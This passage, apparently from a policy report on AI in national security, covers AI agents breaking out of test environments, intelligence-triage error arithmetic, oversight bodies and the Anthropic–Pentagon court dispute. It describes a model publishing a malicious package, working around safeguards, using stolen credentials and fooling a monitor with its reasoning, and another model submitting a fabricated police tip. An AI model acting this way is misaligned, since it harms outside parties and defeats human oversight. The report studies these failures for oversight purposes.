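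Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). The problem therefore extends beyond one developer and one badly configured supplier.

### How the Mythos 5 case unfolded

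Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 to hack a fictional company and said the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The model reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions, using credentials it had found in the exercise.

A document in the exercise indicated that staff would install a Python package that did not yet exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so that the fictional company's machines would install it and expose their credentials.

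At action 81 the model noticed that PyPI's registration page had bot protection, and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but concluded that it was in a simulation after all. One reason it gave was that it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites' identities, although they were genuine. The other was that the machines' date was 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the scene.

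The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it concluded that it needed a phone number to get one. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published the package at around its 1,400th action. Fifteen outside machines installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI took it down.

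Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security firms that routinely examine new software. One firm leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. The model treated the machines as scripted actors in the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because it had told the models they had no internet access. It abandoned that view in September after rerunning parts of the sessions, and said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

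In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the session on its own, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real following only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise a real system, but what had happened earlier in the session led it to a different answer.

Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, changing the evidence it saw. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way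 to upload it in 22% of reruns.

A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agency that gives such a reminder only once, at the start of a long session, may therefore get much less protection from it than a short test suggests.

The model's reasoning even misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model. The system flagged only about 1% of the Mythos 5 actions when it could see the reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results. A human supervisor who reads a model's explanations could plausibly make the same mistake.

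Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had included an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the original incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

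### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions, including some on government websites. On 18 July 2026 it had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

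Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap, and a more explicit instruction removed nearly all attacks on outside targets.

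The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the submission, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

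In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped first. Other models exploited flaws in outside servers or bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", where a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies, said it was changing its training, and switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

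The false tip did no great harm, mainly because a spam filter caught it. Counterterrorism hotlines receive the same kind of message, and a plausible but made-up tip to one could send officers after an innocent person.

### Faulty test sites or a warning for military use

Some observers blame the test sites. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's cases in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the environment had accidentally misled the model. On this view, the incidents are weak evidence about what happens when an analyst asks for a translation on a closed network and reads the answer, because nobody has told that model to attack anything and it cannot reach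 PyPI.

Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the test sites had been properly isolated. The filters on its public products would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

But faulty isolation does not explain all the incidents. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, and Haiku 4.5 was meant to be on the live web, doing an ordinary task. When Anthropic tested several models on simulated coding work outside cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its permitted environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. Models evidently do not have to be told to attack something to behave this way, though the newer models' results are encouraging.

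Other evidence supports the view that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its situation. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns. Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and in reruns it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. This explanation is incomplete for Mythos 5. In its reruns, what it wrote about whether the target was real changed a great deal, but its actions hardly changed. An operator therefore cannot rely on a model to behave well just because it has recognised its situation.

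How much the incidents matter to defence buyers depends mostly on what the model is used for. They are weak evidence about translation or summaries that a person reads, but much stronger evidence about agents that work for hours with access to other systems, particularly in military hacking. A cyber unit tells its model to break into systems, and may need it to run without the filters that would have stopped Mythos 5. Claude Gov's usage policy already permitted such work, and its monitoring could not block it. A closed network would keep such an agent away from PyPI, but not from the databases and accounts on that network.

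The confusion between simulation and reality could also arise in military work, because armed forces rehearse constantly, often with realistic messages and invented enemies. An agency could test for this by giving the model versions of the same task in which the exercise markings are clear, mixed or missing.

### Secrecy, selective disclosure and missing totals

Companies and officials decide which incidents become public. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld others to protect the organisations affected. The accounts of Venezuela and Iran came from unnamed people during a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, when both sides had reasons to emphasise how much the military depended on Claude or how the company's rules hindered it.

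The lack of reported errors in military use is also weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the transcripts. Anthropic had complete logs and still took seven months to find a break-in, so an agency might take much longer to find a wrong name in a summary.

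A failure rate depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic reviewed those runs because the model could have obtained internet access, and the rate among runs that did have access may be far higher. Dividing all seven known break-in runs by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate of about one in 69 million. That lower rate is nearly meaningless because most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity.

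The public has even less information about defence use. Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in July 2025. The Pentagon reported 378 uses to GAO, but that figure counts projects, and one project might handle ten queries a day or a million. Published figures show that GenAI.mil had processed 57 million prompts by May 2026. If one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would have been 57,000 errors, or 570,000 if the rate were one in 100. No published figure shows which rate is closer to the truth, and for the classified networks even the number of prompts is secret.

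## Counterterrorism and counterintelligence: what practitioners and overseers report

Intelligence agencies have published some examples of what they use AI for, but very little about how often it is wrong. Secrecy is one reason. Another is that an agency working against terrorists or spies may never find out whether its software was right, so even its internal records might not show how often it was wrong.

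### Why this work is hard to test for

Terrorists and spies are rare, so nearly all the records that software searches to find them are about other people. Intercepted conversations come in fragments, switch between languages and contain slang, and people who suspect somebody is listening avoid plain words. Benchmarks, by contrast, usually consist of clean text and questions with agreed answers.

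Intelligence work offers few agreed answers to test a tool against. If an officer drops a suspect after reading a reassuring summary and no attack follows, the summary may have been right, or the suspect may have changed plans. If police break up a plot early, nobody learns whether the plotters would have carried it out. An agency can test a tool on its solved cases, but a 95% detection rate there covers only spies the agency caught. The spies it still needs to find probably behaved differently.

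Adversaries also write some of the data. Dover says in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that the field has no mature way yet to avoid manipulation, which leaves even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable. The experiments with planted instructions cover only part of this problem. A forged report or a double agent's story can mislead without a hidden instruction, because even a model's faithful summary of it will be false.

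An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warns that an AI tool connected to several collections of documents may include information in a summary that the user is not cleared to read. Agencies restrict who knows about a counterintelligence case because one of their own people may be the spy, so such a summary could alert the suspect.

A false match can put an innocent person under covert surveillance, which they cannot object to because they do not know about it. A missed match can clear a spy, who then keeps their access. Most software companies learn about mistakes from complaints, which neither of these people will make.

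### One million records

Suppose an agency holds 1,000,000 records, of which 100 matter. The base rate, the share of records that matter, is one in 10,000. The agency's tool flags 95% of the records that matter and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 95 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of the flags are correct. The table shows how the same tool would perform in other settings.

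| Setting | Records that matter | Other records | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |
| Messages between known suspects | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Bulk data | 100 | 999,900 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Bulk data, with twice the false-flag rate | 100 | 999,900 | 95 | 19,998 | 0.47% |

More than 99% of the tool's flags could be false once the agency installed it, even if its error rates were the same as on the balanced set, where a tester would think it was excellent.

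If the false-flag rate doubles in the field, from 1% to 2%, the share of flags that are correct halves. A change of that size is quite plausible. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as the data diverged from their training data. General-purpose models may hold up better than older, narrower ones, but the data they handle will change too.

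Detecting more of the real cases would barely raise the share of correct flags in bulk data, which would still be under 1% at a detection rate of 99%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-flag rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 10,500 irrelevant records. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing about 31,500 independent irrelevant records without a single false flag.

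At five minutes per record, one analyst would need about 21 weeks of full-time work to read all 10,094 flagged records. This could still be worthwhile, because the flagged records include 95 of the 100 that matter, while the same number of records picked at random would be expected to include only one. But fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct, so although a flag is a good reason to read a record, it is a very poor reason to put the person named in it under surveillance.

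The five records that the tool missed are a harder problem. If the agency read 10,000 unflagged records at random, it would find nothing relevant about 95% of the time. But even if the tool had missed 50 of the 100 relevant records, the agency would still find nothing about 60% of the time. Adding known old cases to the stream gives a much better estimate of how many records the tool misses, though only for targets that resemble the old ones.

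### What the agencies have disclosed

In a speech in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave two examples of how its teams use AI. According to Counter Terror Business, they use it to search large numbers of images for one with a gun in it, and to search messages between suspects for a revealing phrase. McCallum also described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from states, according to the Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce's reprint of the speech, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025).

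Both uses make sense given the table. The messages come from people already under investigation, so the base rate is far higher than in bulk data, and an officer can quickly see whether a photograph shows a gun. The image search may not involve a general-purpose model, since image recognition is much older. In his annual speech in October 2026, McCallum listed AI among the threats to Britain, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026).

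CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the coworkers are to help analysts draft key judgements (a report's main conclusions), edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. They would also triage material and flag trends. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

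Accounts of that first report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* calls it fully autonomous. Defense One says the CIA used AI to generate it, which could still have involved a good deal of human checking. Defense One gives neither the report's subject nor any measure of its accuracy, so its account is evidence that the CIA is willing to try this method but doesn't show how well it works.

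The number of AI applications at the FBI doubled in 2025, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The Justice Department's inventory for that year lists 315 AI entries, 188 of them active, but omits some information because of legal and policy restrictions. Fox News reported that Kash Patel, as FBI director, wrote of an AI project to assist investigators and analysts in national security. According to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*, he has also said that AI in the counterterrorism programme gives "instantaneous results" and that cooperation with technology companies helped to prevent a school shooting in New York. Even if the New York account is right, a success does not show how many other leads were false, since even the tool in the bulk-data example would produce 95 successes.

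### Why practitioners want the models

The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in the foreword to Hughes and colleagues' study that without AI "we risk drowning in data". Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach British analytical standards, which require assessments to be comprehensive. This is a strong argument, because an agency misses whatever is in the intercepts that nobody reads.

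*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. Asked about military uses of AI, 61% named intelligence analysis and threat assessment among the most significant opportunities, second only to cyber defence (73%). Respondents often also warned about invented facts and excessive trust in the output. Some expected AI to combine sources on a scale far beyond human ability, while others treated anything it produced as provisional until an analyst had checked it.

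The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supported the survey, and the respondents are not a random sample. Their answers are a useful record of what experienced people expect, but they do not measure whether a model makes analysts more accurate.

Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by the consultancy Deloitte, which estimated that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year by helping with tasks such as transcription and research. The estimate predates today's language models, which can do more of this work. But it does not show how much of the saved time would go on checking, and Hughes and colleagues warn that corroborating AI output by hand could use up all of it.

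*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, suggests that analysts might feasibly delegate routine updates and summaries of fragmented reporting if people check the work. It also warns that instant summaries can be "full of lies". Checking is easiest when the analyst has the original file. The analyst can catch an invented meeting by looking for it there, but a missing meeting is harder to notice because the analyst has to read the whole file to find the omission.

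Even rough machine translation can be valuable, because it lets an analyst who does not speak the language decide which messages a linguist should read first. The linguist can then retranslate anything that might support a decision about a person. Errors in the machine translation still matter if they make an important message seem unimportant.

### When analysts defer to the tool

Human review protects people only if reviewers disagree with the tool when it is wrong. If a reviewer in the bulk-data example accepted one false flag in ten, about 1,000 irrelevant records would go forward alongside the 95 that matter. But a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false flags in a row may well dismiss the real one that follows.

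The best British evidence on trust in AI comes from a study by Hughes and colleagues for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. The researchers work at or with CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's centre for security research. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials received assessments supposedly informed by an AI classifier. The officials questioned these assessments much more closely than they would normally question other intelligence, which seems at first to show that deference to AI is not a problem. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain causes, and thought its output could trigger an investigation but could not justify high-stakes action alone.

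This caution makes sense when real targets are rare, but analysts may not show it in their daily work. The officials knew that AI was involved and that researchers were watching them, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. They were also responding to an imaginary classifier, not a language model, whereas an analyst may be working to a deadline from a fluent AI-written draft. The study excluded deliberate tampering by adversaries and the use of AI to justify investigations or warrant applications, where a mistake is most likely to affect a particular person.

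Hughes and colleagues describe how deference to AI could survive a later human check. If an early AI report predicts an imminent attack, decision-makers may stay alarmed even after analysts conclude that the risk is lower, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The example is hypothetical, but it bears on the CIA's plan to have AI help draft key judgements. An analyst who starts from a drafted conclusion may spend the available time improving it instead of looking for a different one. Dover worries that, over a longer period, analysts will lose the skills they need to find the machine's errors, even as finding those errors becomes their job.

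A poorly chosen statistic can also lead people to defer to a tool. The tool in the bulk-data example is right for 99.0% of records, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right for 99.99%. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts start from detailed measures, including error rates, then reduce them to the model's accuracy and consistency, and finally to one confidence rating. Busy ministers need something short, but for rare targets the rating should reflect the share of flags that are correct, which overall accuracy does not show.

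The officials in the exercise wanted other sources to corroborate the AI's findings, and the arithmetic supports this. If a second check had the same error rates as the tool but made its mistakes independently, applying it to the 10,094 flagged records would leave about 90 true flags and 100 false ones, so nearly half would be right. Asking the same model again would help much less, since it would probably repeat its mistakes, and a second report from the same double agent would not help.

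### What overseers have examined

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) approves and inspects the use of covert powers such as interception. In 2024 it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). That year it also defined its remit over AI, which includes AI that supports an application for covert powers, analyses the data obtained or manages how long an agency keeps it. Off-the-shelf products and AI features inside ordinary software count, so a commercial language model that summarises intercepted messages would be covered.

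IPCO's inspectors now use this framework to identify cases for oversight. They pay particular attention to whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion, and to intrusion on people who are not the target. Officers would clearly be intruding on such people if they read about each of the 9,999 people falsely flagged in the bulk-data example. IPCO's technical advisers have also joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

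In the annual report's chapter on technology, IPCO explains what it wants to examine but gives no error rates for any AI system. It promises an update in its 2025 report, which was not yet listed on its *Annual Reports* page in August 2026. The intelligence agencies reported more errors to IPCO in 2024 than in the previous year, though none met the definition of a serious error. This offers limited reassurance about AI because these errors concern compliance with the rules on covert powers, and a misleading summary of lawfully intercepted messages might not count as one.

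The commissioner's technology panel has written a framework for judging whether a particular AI model is a proportionate way to achieve an operation's aims. IPCO (2025) stresses in its spring newsletter that the framework does not replace the legal test of proportionality. It could still prompt a useful question about how many unconnected people a tool will flag for each real target. To answer it, the agency would have to estimate the base rate and measure the false-flag rate on its own data. IPCO itself has less money for such work, since its allocation for 2025/26 was about 4% lower than the year before.

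The closest American equivalent among published reviews is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Congress ordered the audit, partly to find out what was holding back adoption. The audit examined policies and procedures rather than the accuracy of any tool. The FBI was then at an early stage of integrating AI. Its AI Ethics Council reviewed each proposed use, including its risks, its effects on privacy and the plan for monitoring it, and then took a majority vote.

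The council can only review AI that the FBI knows about. FBI staff told the auditors that suppliers may build AI into a product without disclosing it, and that the bureau usually lacks the list of software components that would reveal it. Agents could therefore use AI unknowingly and without review. One official was also concerned that suppliers are not required to have the accuracy of these hidden features independently tested. The FBI had arranged accuracy tests with NIST for some facial recognition tools, which shows that a specialised test is possible when the task is well defined.

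The Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office had one AI tool, which sorted and summarised open-source foreign reporting on drugs. Another intelligence agency had developed and vetted it. Borrowing a tool saves a small office a lot of work, but the other agency's vetting may not have covered the same topics or languages. The office was still producing about 800 intelligence products a month by hand, without a backlog, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that it look for ways to use more AI. Those products and their source reports would make a good test set, since the office could compare a model's version with what its analysts had written.

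### Which tasks a general test informs

A general test is most informative when the task resembles ordinary office work and the person using the output can see what is wrong with it. The table ranks common intelligence tasks by how well they meet these two conditions, starting with the best match.

| Task | How much a general test helps | What the agency still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft or checking it against house standards | A lot | Whether edits change the meaning |
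| Summarising a file that the analyst can consult | Quite a lot | Omissions, and errors with specialist terms |
| Translating | A lot for clear text in major languages, little for dialect or code words | Accuracy on its own intercepts |
| Searching known suspects' messages or images | Somewhat | How many relevant items the tool misses |
| Triaging bulk reports | Very little | The base rate, false flags and misses in its own data |
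| Linking records to one person | Very little | False links among similar names |
| Judging intent or predicting who will attack | Almost not at all | Often impossible to measure directly |

An agency can close much of the gap for dialect and code words at modest cost by having linguists mark a sample of the model's translations.

Linking records ranks below triage because the number of possible mistakes grows much faster than the number of records. A million records make about 500 billion pairs. If software compared them all and wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million, it would create about 500,000 false links. Real systems avoid this by comparing only records that already look alike, but those are the hardest to tell apart. A benchmark of distinctive names would be a poor test of how a system handles two cousins who share a name that is spelled differently in two databases.

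Predictions about individuals come last. A 2020 study that GCHQ commissioned from RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that AI was unlikely to predict threats from would-be terrorists, according to City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats*. Current models are far more capable, but attackers are still rare and agencies still have few confirmed cases to test on. Drafting key judgements also belongs partly in this category when they concern an adversary's intentions. An agency could still measure how far a model's draft influences its analysts by comparing the conclusions they reach with and without it.

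## Who controls and monitors a model after delivery

After a company delivers a model to a classified network, it normally cannot read the prompts, block a request or repair a fault. The agency that uses the model takes over those jobs. Whether anyone notices an abuse, or a month of bad translations, depends on what the system records, who reads the records and what the reader can do about them. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much say a developer should keep.

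### One request in three settings

Suppose an official asks a model to list everyone who has been in contact with a certain journalist. Monitoring that request takes four steps. First, the system has to record the prompt, the answer and anything the model did. Next, a filter, a complaint or a spot check has to pick out the request. Someone with access to the record then has to read it. Finally, that person or someone else needs the power to block the request, suspend the user or switch off the model.

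On a commercial cloud, the developer can take all four steps. Its software checks requests as they arrive, and its staff can close an account or tighten a filter the same day. The customer's administrators can often read their users' records. Independent researchers can buy access to the same product and test it for faults.

A government cloud is a separate set of servers that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for public bodies, with stricter rules on who may handle the data. The agency and the cloud host typically keep the records there, and the contract determines what the developer may see. Independent researchers can test the public version of the model, but not with the agency's instructions, documents and tools.

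On a closed classified network, the developer may be unable to control or monitor the model at all. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov might have given the request about the journalist a high risk score, but only people with access to the network could have read it. The official's own unit, which may have wanted the list, would be best placed to do so.

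| Who might notice or stop the request | Commercial cloud | Government cloud | Closed network, as with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's filters | Can block it | Depends on the contract | Can only score it |
| Developer's staff | Can review it and close the account | Depends on the contract | See nothing |
| The organisation using the model | Can review it and stop the user | Can review it and stop the user | Can review it and stop the user |
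| Outside overseers | Can ask for records if the law allows | Can ask for records | Can ask for records if their staff have clearance |
| Independent researchers | Can test the same product | Can test only the public version | Can test only the public version |

An inspector general, or a body such as Britain's IPCO, can ask for a system's records only if it knows the system exists. Legislators have even less direct access and mostly see what an agency puts in its reports. Pentagon staff now write some of these reports with GenAI.mil.

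Logs are of little use if nobody has time to read them. GenAI.mil handled about 57 million prompts in its first five months, or roughly 380,000 a day. If a filter flagged 1% of them and a reviewer spent two minutes on each, the reviews would take about 16 people working eight hours every day. The public record doesn't show how many people review GenAI.mil's logs, or what score on Claude Gov would have triggered a review.

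Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, so an agency would benefit from storing a model's actions and reasoning separately and having reviewers look at the actions first.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

The Pentagon did not at first object to Anthropic's contract limits. While they were in force, the department's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

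From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft contract terms by email. Amodei wrote that the limits were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it wanted to.

Anthropic was also willing to discuss exceptions. By Michael's account, the company said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to ask for one. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The Pentagon had good reason to dislike the idea, since a commander could hardly wait for a company to answer during an operation, but the exceptions would have loosened limits that already applied.

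On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national defence needs.

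Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the US military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

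Hegseth also had to notify congressional committees. The law allows such a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but his letters to the committees did not describe any that the Pentagon had considered.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts.

The older law, section 3252, began as part of a defence authorisation act and covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation made under it on 26 March, and the government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a brief for the other case. On 27 August Lin set the designation aside, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing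 beforehand, and applied the law to a company that did not fit its definition.

By then the government had largely abandoned its main technical argument. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Nothing in the record explained how, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

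The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, citing its reluctance to engage in "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

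Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, in an opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to stop it from working, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that are never updated.

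The two courts largely agree about the technology. A developer cannot access or change a model it has delivered to a closed network, but it decides what the next one will be like. The results differ mainly because the laws define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

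The ruling could discourage safety work. Every developer changes how its model behaves through training, and a new version that refuses more requests denies its user some function. The case concerned a company that had rejected a contract term, so the court might not treat extra caution in a model as a supply-chain risk, but suppliers cannot be sure. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns of the resulting uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A company with a large defence contract may decide that a more permissive model is the safer commercial choice.

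Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law therefore remained in force going into December 2026.

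### Whether either side's worry was justified

The Pentagon's supporters say it cannot rely on a supplier that might object at a critical moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. No evidence supports the worry about a remote shutdown, but the worry about the contract is more reasonable. If a commander used Claude in a way the contract prohibited, Anthropic could have sued or refused to supply the next version, leaving the Pentagon with an ageing model.

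Anthropic argued that the limits should stay because it knew its models' weaknesses better than the customer did. That is plausible, since it trained them, though it could not see how they performed on classified material. The bigger problem is that the bans were promises, and only the Pentagon could check whether they were kept.

The court record contains one case of a developer asking about a particular use. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which press reports in the record identify as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

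That episode probably harmed outside monitoring more than the loss of the two contract limits did. Anthropic could not have learned about the operation from its own safeguards, so asking a business partner was one of its few ways to follow up. Other suppliers have now seen that asking such a question can contribute to a company losing its defence business.

### Moving the work to other models

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. The department missed that deadline. In mid-September about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved, and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to the South Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which attributes the delay to the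 number of systems Claude was built into.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change had caused no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). This is weak evidence because Palantir sells Maven. His claim also concerns whether the work continued, and a system can keep running while its translations get worse.

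Michael drew a different lesson, telling Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whoever made it. Using several suppliers protects an agency from losing its only model, but it also requires more testing. An agency that runs three models has three sets of weaknesses to learn about, and what its analysts knew about Claude's behavior does not apply to ChatGPT or Grok. During the seven months in which the Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic, it also acquired new models with a much shorter record in classified work.

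### Terms that other developers accepted

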